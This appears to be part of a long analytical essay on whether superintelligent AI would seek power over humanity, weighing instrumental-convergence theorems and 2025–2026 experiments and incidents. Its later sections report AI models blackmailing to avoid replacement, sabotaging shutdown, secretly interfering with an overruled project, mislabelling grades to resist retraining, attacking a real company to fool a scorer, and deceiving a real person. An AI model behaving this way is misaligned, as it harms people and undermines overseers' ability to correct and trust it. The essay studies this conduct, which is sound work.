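AI systems could also acquire human drives without evolving them, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people write about ambition, jealousy and the fear of death. In his essay on HAL, Boudry concedes that these models can imitate human lying and manipulation. He considers this reason enough not to give today's AI agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account.

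He thinks this behaviour is role-play, including the blackmail in a well-known test where a model threatened an executive to avoid being replaced. A model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it would write love letters in a romance. Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wing pattern misleads predators is more likely to survive and pass on its genes, but a model already in use gains no such benefit from being believed.

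By this definition, Boudry may well be right that the models don't deceive. But because the definition ties deception to evolutionary interests, it can't be used to predict what a model will do. The executive would receive the blackmail message either way. Whether a model is role-playing or has a real motive still matters for prediction, because role-play should stop when the story changes, while a stable motive should persist across many different situations, including ones where the model has no script to follow.

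Researchers can test whether an AI has a stable motive of this kind, and reporting one they found would not be anthropomorphism, because they would have evidence for it. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, defends talk of AI "drives" as "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that the group treats such talk as the only way to make sense of what AI systems do. He also thinks the group misreads a critic, Séb Krier of Google, who doubts that an individual system must have goals coherent enough to make it a single agent. Krier's doubt is reasonable, but the fact that AI didn't evolve doesn't settle whether he is right.

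The same problem affects LeCun's explanation of recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments that are supposed to contain the agents. A leak explains how an agent could get out, but not why it did.

### Gratitude, mercy and wisdom

The argument about natural selection also applies to traits people would want a superintelligence to have. Natural selection produced compassion and gratitude in humans, whose ancestors raised children, helped relatives and returned favours. It did not produce AI systems, so they need not have these traits. Anyone who uses this argument to dismiss the idea that a superintelligence would be ambitious can't also assume that it would be merciful.

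Yudkowsky and Soares say that neither fairness nor vengefulness comes automatically with intelligence. Boudry also criticises an optimist, the writer Noah Smith, for expecting AIs to subjugate people but treat them as "well-cared-for pets". Boudry asks why an AI would want to dominate the world at all, let alone keep pets. A superintelligence might not want to own humans or kill them.

Others hope that a superintelligence would be wise enough to develop good goals on its own. Russell replies that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues more carefully that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agrees that it might understand them perfectly well, but says they would be none of its concern. His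 reply shows that understanding doesn't guarantee concern, but it leaves open how often the two would go together in practice and whether moral reasoning might influence a superintelligence.

It is no safer to assume that a superintelligence would be obedient. Boudry quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who sees no reason to believe that a superintelligence would do anything except wait for input, "just as it was designed to do". Kaplan's view is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanomorphism. Ordinary machines usually wait for instructions, but people disagree about whether a superintelligence would behave as its designers intended.

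AI companies deliberately train their systems to be helpful, and nobody is known to be training one to take revenge on humanity, so there is some reason to expect friendly behaviour without projecting human motives onto machines. How well such training would hold up in a superintelligence is an empirical question.

### Which arguments survive the charge

Great intelligence alone is not evidence that a superintelligence would hate people, resent them or want to rule as a human conqueror might. The charge of anthropomorphism therefore defeats the claim that it would kill people for those reasons, unless there is evidence that a particular system has such motives. The charge also weakens comparisons with human conquest. Russell's comparison with gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans, is stronger because people endangered gorillas largely by taking their land and hunting them, without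 hating them as a species. It shows how vulnerable humans might be to a more intelligent agent, but does not show what that agent would want.

Hendrycks's argument still gives good reason to expect selfish behaviour from AI systems, whatever they do or don't feel, but only if they begin to reproduce and compete outside human control. The argument from human writing depends on whether models acquire stable motives from that writing.

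The argument from indifference also withstands this objection, because it doesn't assume human motives. It does assume that a superintelligence would have a persistent goal that gives people little weight, and that power over people would be useful for that goal. Boudry has good reason to demand evidence of the persistent goal. But neither the elephants nor Pinker's point about women is evidence that a machine wouldn't resist being switched off in order to finish a calculation.

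## Would most goals lead a superintelligence to seek power over humans?

A superintelligence with a calculation to finish has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death. Advocates of instrumental convergence argue that almost any goal would give a superintelligence reason to preserve itself and to seek power more generally. If they are right, people could predict that it would seek power over them even without knowing its ultimate goal. That would establish step 4 of the argument for extinction. Several researchers have tried to prove a similar claim mathematically, but their results are much weaker.

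### From useful to catastrophic

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that harmless goals are not enough to make an AI system harmless. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", which are tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Designers who know about a drive may therefore be able to remove it.

A stock example, from Bostrom, is an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, and also to acquire resources, because it could make more paperclips with more steel and electricity. It has a reason to keep its goal too, because there would be fewer paperclips if someone changed that goal to preventing them. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals. He also expected goal-seeking systems to improve themselves.

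In 2012 Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, inferring from the usefulness of such things that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. He distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. *Goal Realization.* Some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
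2. *Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.* They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, partly because they would fail and partly because they don't find the prospect appealing.

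A superintelligence might not share these scruples. But then the prediction that it would seize power depends on its lack of scruples, which is step 3 of the argument for extinction, as well as on the usefulness of power.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove instrumental convergence, and is partly a response to the charge of anthropomorphism. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent moves step by step among a finite number of states. A reward function specifies how much each state is worth. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. An agent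 with γ close to 1 is very patient.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. For a given reward function, let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and let V\*(s) be the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from s. Then

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)] over a range of reward functions

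Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient. A state has a lot of power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions.

Their main example has eight states. From a starting point, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has an entrance and two inner spots, and the agent can't leave a room after entering it. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either spot indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in one spot but must step away from the other after each visit.

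Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the reward for shutdown, which averages 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can settle in the better of two spots, and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3. A very patient agent in the left-hand room can expect less, 7/12, because it can use one of the spots only every other step. So the agent has the most power in the right-hand room and the least when shut down.

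### What "most goals" means

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all its permutations, which are the different ways of distributing the same rewards among the states. They say a result holds for most reward functions when it holds for most of these permutations, so the theorem doesn't require random rewards.

Suppose one state is worth a point per visit and the other seven are worth nothing. There are eight such reward functions, one for each state. Shutting down is best under one of them, going left under three, and going right under three. Under the last, the point is at the starting state, where the agent can never return, so its choice makes no difference.

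The proof relies on swapping rewards. An agent in the right-hand room can do the equivalent of anything it could do in the left-hand room. So whenever a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes going right better. Every version of the reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right, so the versions that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

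Shutdown is the option chosen least often because it is a single state that the agent can't leave. With random rewards, a very patient agent in the example would go right about 47% of the time, go left 29% and shut itself down 24%. If it had 999 other places to settle, shutdown would be best only 0.1% of the time. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost can only stay on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

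Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. The researchers also conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Their proof covers only optimal agents in a finite, fully observable world. They acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. Even optimal agents don't always choose the most powerful position, because one with fewer options may serve their goal better. In another of their examples with random rewards, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is the best choice only a third of the time.

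*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that are not optimal and can't observe everything. The result now covers many procedures that people can retarget, or direct towards different outcomes by changing the goal or some other setting. If an agent has more outcomes available when it stays on, more of the settings will lead it to stay on.

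Turner has since criticised his original framing of the theorem. He now thinks it is wrong to assume that a trained system wants reward. Reward changes a system during training, but the resulting system may care about something else, much as a child whose parents praise her for tidying may come to like tidy rooms rather than praise. He considers optimal policies a misleading starting point for thinking about real AI systems. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose actions to bring about some outcome, but they don't establish whether training produces such agents.

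### Dreamland and the old lady

An agent that resists shutdown doesn't necessarily want to rule anyone. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues define power as being in a good position to achieve goals, and an agent might want to be in that position to save the whales. To show that an agent that avoids shutdown would also disempower humanity, Turner and colleagues would need to show that it regards disempowering people as necessary, or at least as its best option. An AI with enough hidden backup copies might be safe from shutdown without governing anybody.

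Thorstad also challenges the way the theorem counts goals. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. The agent can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each of the two rooms, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering Dreamland over either room.

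If AI systems would tend to enter Dreamland, engineers could make them safe by telling them about it. More plausibly, an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are nearly the same and value them about equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and there is no longer much reason to expect it to avoid shutdown just because shutdown is only one state.

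The count depends on how someone divides the world into states. A defender of the theorem could reply that real goals are about things like paperclips, bridges and patients, which Dreamland doesn't contain. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on information about what AI systems will want, and the theorem was supposed to work without it.

Thorstad's most important objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each inner spot on the left at 2, and each inner spot on the right at 1. It will shut itself down. Swapping the values of shutdown and one spot on the right would make it go right instead, but the agent acts on the values it actually has. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

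Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most permutations of his values would favour a crime. But a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make him any more likely to have grown up to be a criminal. He argues that a superintelligence with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity to learn values similarly wouldn't need luck to end up with harmless ones.

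This objection succeeds if the theorem is taken as a prediction about actual systems. Turner and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad has shown that a superintelligence's values would depend on how training works, which we can't learn by counting permutations, but he hasn't shown that training will make those values good.

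Training could also make AI systems avoid shutdown more often than the count suggests. A company has no use for a factory robot that switches itself off instead of working, so its engineers will select robots that prefer to keep working. The engineers would also like the robots to stop when told to, but they risk selecting robots that would keep working anyway.

### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, then uses decision theory, the study of rational choice, to work out what such an agent would be likely to do. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires, and making choices that give it more choices later. He doesn't find a bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

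A bias doesn't guarantee an outcome, just as a coin slightly biased towards heads still often lands tails. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, adds that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. For example, a conqueror can no longer make a voluntary agreement with the country he has conquered.

Other philosophers doubt more of the thesis. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin (2024) examines what it means to "promote" a goal and concludes that arguments from instrumental convergence give people no reason to be scared.

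### Tarsney's partial vindication

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to Thorstad, who made an earlier version of the argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and tries to prove it with fewer assumptions than Turner and colleagues made.

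Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. For example, one plan might give a 70% chance of outcome A and a 30% chance of outcome B. Roughly speaking, an agent is more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

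He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its values are random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no pattern of values ruled out except indifference between all outcomes. A type of power is *weakly* convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose more of it as less, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more of it than less, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses more of it with probability 1.

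Tarsney first considers power as *inclusion*. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Suppose a small position lets an agent secure A or B, and a large position also lets it secure C. Leaving ties aside, C is the agent's favourite a third of the time, and then it chooses the large position. Otherwise it does equally well in both and flips a coin. It therefore chooses the large position with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or 2/3. Tarsney proves that power as inclusion is always strictly convergent but never absolutely convergent (Proposition 1).

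Power as *interiority* is more demanding. The stronger position must extend the set of lotteries in every direction, so that an agent can get more of whatever it wants. Suppose an agent in the weak position can give any one outcome a 40% chance and the other two 30% each, while an agent in the strong position can give any one outcome a 60% chance and the other two 20% each. An agent that values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0 can expect a value of 0.55 in the weak position and 0.7 in the strong one. An agent with different values would also prefer the strong position, unless it was indifferent between all three outcomes. This type of power is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2).

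Gallow has warned that defining power as the ability to achieve one's ends can make the claim that power is valuable trivially true. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents will take risks to gain power. The agent in the last example would gamble on reaching the strong position even with up to a 21% chance of ending up with C, its worst outcome, instead.

The results also support some of Omohundro's drives. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from doing nothing. An agent that survives can usually still get that lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Money and energy may improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, whatever that is, although Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

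However, real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so one set of lotteries rarely contains another. Tarsney therefore also considers *permuted inclusion*, in which one position counts as at least as powerful as another if its lotteries would include all of the other's after someone relabelled the outcomes. This brings him close to the method of Turner and colleagues, but it is only weakly convergent (Proposition 3). He gives an example in which an agent must choose between a single lottery and a pair of lotteries:

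| Option | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Pair, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Pair, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If A and B swap names, the first lottery in the pair becomes the single lottery, so the pair offers more power by this definition. But an agent that prefers A to B takes the single lottery, and an agent that prefers B to A takes the pair. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so the extra lottery doesn't make it more likely to choose power.

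### When power can't be ranked

A better definition of power cannot completely solve the problem either. Tarsney proves that no convergent measure of power can rank every pair of positions unless more is known about the agent's values.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two positions. In the "shield" position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the "spear" position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with everything except one terrible outcome prefers the shield, because it can rule that outcome out, while the spear would leave an 8% chance of it. An agent that cares about only one wonderful outcome prefers the spear, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. We can't tell which position a random agent is more likely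 to choose without knowing how often agents are easy or hard to please.

Many real decisions involve gaining some kinds of influence and losing others. For example, an AI might have to choose between secretly copying itself to other computers and keeping its operators' trust. Instrumental convergence doesn't predict which it would choose.

### Power within reach

Tarsney argues that convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power over the ten outcomes could avoid the terrible one or secure the wonderful one, so it would have no reason to prefer the shield or the spear. No real agent could have absolute power, but Tarsney points out that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

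This point matters most for a superintelligence that nobody can restrain. People who want more power usually have to contend with rivals, police and voters, and most attempts to seize a country fail, with severe consequences for those who make them. A superintelligence outside human control would have much less to fear from trying. Losing control of it could make power much easier and safer for it to get, without changing its goals. So anyone convinced that control is impossible has some reason to think power-seeking more likely, at least among systems that human resistance would otherwise have deterred.

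But other superintelligences might be able to restrain one that humans can't. Tarsney expects convergence to predict relatively little in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute power and trying to get it is very risky.

He also notes that near-absolute power would be less tempting to an agent that can expect a very good result without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 98% chance of designing a good bridge if it cooperates with people, and a 99.9% chance if it first takes over the world. Takeover adds 1.9 percentage points, so the AI does better by cooperating if it cares about people keeping control of their future even a fiftieth as much as it cares about the bridge. It would take over only if it cared about human control less than that, or if it had a more open-ended goal, such as building as many bridges as possible. Thorstad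 calls the open-ended case "rapid swamping", because achievable gains in one goal become large enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity.

So the prediction still depends on the superintelligence's goals, but they need not be malicious or even unusual.

### How goal-directed would it have to be?

Tarsney's proofs assume an agent that always maximises expected utility, which no physical system can do perfectly because the calculations are too demanding. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat is barely goal-directed, and one that can also open and close the windows is slightly more so. A system near the far end of the spectrum would keep a room at 68 degrees by any effective means, including funding research, changing its owner's culture and building a mining empire.

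Grace thinks many useful systems could be "weak pseudo-agents", which are less like utility maximisers than humans are. A household robot might run on a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together make it tidy the house reliably. It would not look for new ways to make houses tidy, and it would have no reason to seize a power station to keep itself running. Similarly, an AI that makes Walmart more profitable could plan and forecast without trying to manipulate everyone on Earth.

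Companies want AI systems that can work out for themselves how to achieve an objective, because this saves human labour. But Grace points out that companies also have a reason to limit how goal-directed these systems are. If extreme goal-directedness tends to produce disasters, milder versions will tend to produce smaller unwelcome surprises, which customers will also dislike. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules predictably to staff who help the company succeed in unexpected ways.

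An AI might also make itself more goal-directed. According to coherence arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences can do badly by its own standards, so it has a reason to make them consistent. Grace doubts that this would reliably produce a utility maximiser. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices its inconsistency about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

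Grace's argument was more reassuring in 2022 than it is now. She described a possible future in which people mostly wanted systems that transform inputs in known ways, as image generators do. Companies have since worked hard to build agents that pursue long tasks on their own. A superintelligence that could run a research programme for years would also have to find new ways around obstacles, which the tidying robot can't do. But she is right that nobody knows how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. A system could be persistent enough to complete a ten-year project without treating every human decision as an obstacle.

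### Power over people and the power to kill

Some version of instrumental convergence holds despite these objections. A superintelligence that consistently pursued an open-ended goal, gave people little or no weight, and could get near-absolute power with little effort or risk would have a strong reason to take it. Researchers have not shown that most systems people might build would meet these conditions.

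An agent that seeks power doesn't always take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, Tarsney thinks power must depend at least partly on who can stop whom. People probably wouldn't defer to a superintelligence about everything, so if it sought near-absolute power, it would probably have to disempower them.

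Disempowerment could lead to mass death if the superintelligence used its power for something humans could not survive, or if it killed people to stop them from threatening its position. Each possibility needs its own argument, because a superintelligence with power over people could still leave them alone.

Keeping options open can even be a reason not to kill people. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their results suggest that most reward functions would favour not breaking the vase immediately, because the robot can break it later but can't unbreak it. Killing everyone would also be irreversible, and a superintelligence that spared people could still kill them later. But people, unlike a vase, might try to stop the superintelligence, and they use land and energy that it might want for something else.

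## What do today's AI systems show about what AI wants?

Researchers can't observe how a superintelligence would treat people who get in its way, but since 2025 they have observed weaker AI agents in similar positions, both in staged experiments and, unintentionally, on the open internet. Agents have blackmailed fictional employees and attacked a real company. Investigators know fairly well what the agents did but much less about why they did it, which is what the prediction of human extinction depends on.

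### Blackmail and shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put AI models from several developers in a fictional scenario where an engineer was about to replace them. The models could try to stop him by threatening to expose his affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1, which had the lowest rate, 79%. In a deliberately extreme version, the models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert that would have saved his life. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) confirms that some models took harmful actions in this version too.

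A model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement might want to survive, or it might only want to finish its work. It might also be continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event, as Boudry believes. The blackmail rates fit all three explanations.

Shutdown tests help to separate the first explanation from the second. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and sometimes did so even when Palisade had told it to comply. A team at Google DeepMind built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, running 1,000 episodes of each version. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the results:

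| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of episodes. It often just tried to submit its answers early. When it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini across 500 episodes.

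Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind accepts that the models may have a mild preference for surviving, but Palisade thinks they resisted mainly to complete their task, so neither group claims that the models fear death.

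A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is an example of instrumental convergence, and that the clearer instructions worked only because current models prioritize obedience over finishing the task. One of the researchers replied that "being shut down would stop me from doing this task" is a much narrower thought than a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment provides no evidence of the general tendency. He is right about the experiment, but the argument for extinction needs only the narrower thought if the superintelligence's task is open-ended.

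A perfect score also doesn't prove that resistance never happens. If something never happens in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that received a million shutdown instructions would resist about 3,000 of them. This estimate applies only to situations like the one in the test, and the Google DeepMind team doesn't claim that its instructions would work everywhere.

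### How later models behave

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on the 2025 test. The company now thinks the blackmail came largely from the pre-trained model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, and that later training did too little to discourage it. At the time, nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, in which the model never had to act on its own.

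Anthropic first tried to correct this by training on examples of a model resisting very similar temptations, but that reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked equally well. This is encouraging because the model had learned something that carried over to situations unlike its training.

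The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less encouraging. After Anthropic trained it on invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, it almost stopped blackmailing people in tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from its training. A good score on a familiar test can therefore mean that training removed one behaviour but not its cause. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

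Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 2026 models. In one scenario, the model is the main research agent on a fictional project that will remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent has objected, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes interfered openly without permission.

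In another experiment, researchers asked Claude models to grade transcripts in which a model had refused, on ethical grounds, to do what its operator wanted, such as maintaining a system for political surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers told the models that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they said that the "compliant" label would have that effect instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the stated consequences of a label influenced whether the models chose it.

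Neither survival nor power looks like the main motive in either experiment. Judging by their written reasoning, the models seem to have acted on moral objections, though Lynch and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not be a fair guide. The researchers also searched for failures and chose scenarios that some models were especially likely to care about, so these rates don't indicate how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. In a third scenario, DeepSeek V4 was too obedient. When a startup founder asked for help hiding a suspicious payment to himself, it tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs.

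A superintelligence that deceived people for moral reasons would still be outside their control. Whether they survived would depend on how its morality led it to treat them, and opposition to surveillance is only weak evidence of that.

Research at the University of California adds another possible motive. In experiments, models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. Fortune (2026) reports several explanations from the researchers, including imitation of human loyalty, a general aversion to harming other agents, and "something resembling AI solidarity". An aversion to harming other agents might protect humans too, whereas solidarity could lead AI systems to side with each other against humans.

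### Agents outside the laboratory

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

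The agents wanted a passing score. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by a wish to steal the answers. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents joined the attack to find solutions to their own tasks or to gain access to shared resources, and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

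Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. That is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive, although the end of a run may not be much like death for a model with hundreds of other copies running. It also means that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without personal ambition. At least one agent refused to take part. According to the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, it judged the activity malicious.

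Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" to analyse the transcripts. Their evidence about motives comes mostly from what the agents under investigation wrote while reasoning, and almost all of it dates from a single week. The investigation did not cover related activity that OpenAI has described from before and after that week.

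The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a similar problem in its own tests later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them in one agent's sustained effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a real person into accepting harmful code. The person refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents didn't have to break out of anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled their developers' safety filters.

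AISI thinks the agents acted this way to complete the task. It had misconfigured some runs, which led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But in other runs, agents did the same even though they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told them not to deceive anyone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. It also can't tell to what extent the agents believed they were dealing with real people.

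The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### Indifference on a small scale

In both incidents, agents acted outside human authority and harmed people, or tried to, while pursuing a task. Neither investigation reported that any agent wanted to eliminate people, or even rule them. The economist Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a "rogue" AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, classifies the attack as misbehavior.

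People who expect extinction can reply that they predicted exactly this behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted indifference, not hatred, and agents that attack a company to pass a test are disregarding people in pursuit of something else. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The Astral Codex Ten essay asks whether an agent would have hacked a researcher's self-driving car and killed him if he had been about to discover the attack. Nobody knows, and the emergency-alert test of 2025 gives little reason to be confident that it wouldn't have.

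The reply has some force, but we should also expect the same incidents from agents that care somewhat about people and are bad at knowing when to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, and that he considers incidents like these twice as likely if that is true as if it is false. He should then raise his 10% to about 18%, which is a substantial change but not enough to bring him to Anna's view.

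Better evidence would come from cases in which an agent had to seriously harm someone to complete its task. An agent that cheats on a test but won't injure anybody is much less dangerous than one that is as willing to injure people as it is to cheat. We can learn little about this from the July incidents, because the agents didn't need to hurt anyone physically.

### Amodei on whether power-seeking is inevitable

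Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between these two readings in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which Kahn (2026) covered for Fortune in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei imagines powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it tried, so the important question is whether it would choose to.

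He reconstructs the argument that it inevitably would as follows. Developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks. Gaining power helps with many of them, so the model learns to seek power in general, either because it comes to value power itself or because it reasons that power would help with whatever task it has. It then treats the real world as one more task and seeks power there too.

Amodei objects that this is a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for a proof. After more than a decade of building AI systems, he has become sceptical of neat stories about what training will produce. He thinks this argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal. In his view, Anthropic's research suggests that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among them. Later training can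 also teach a model *how* to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

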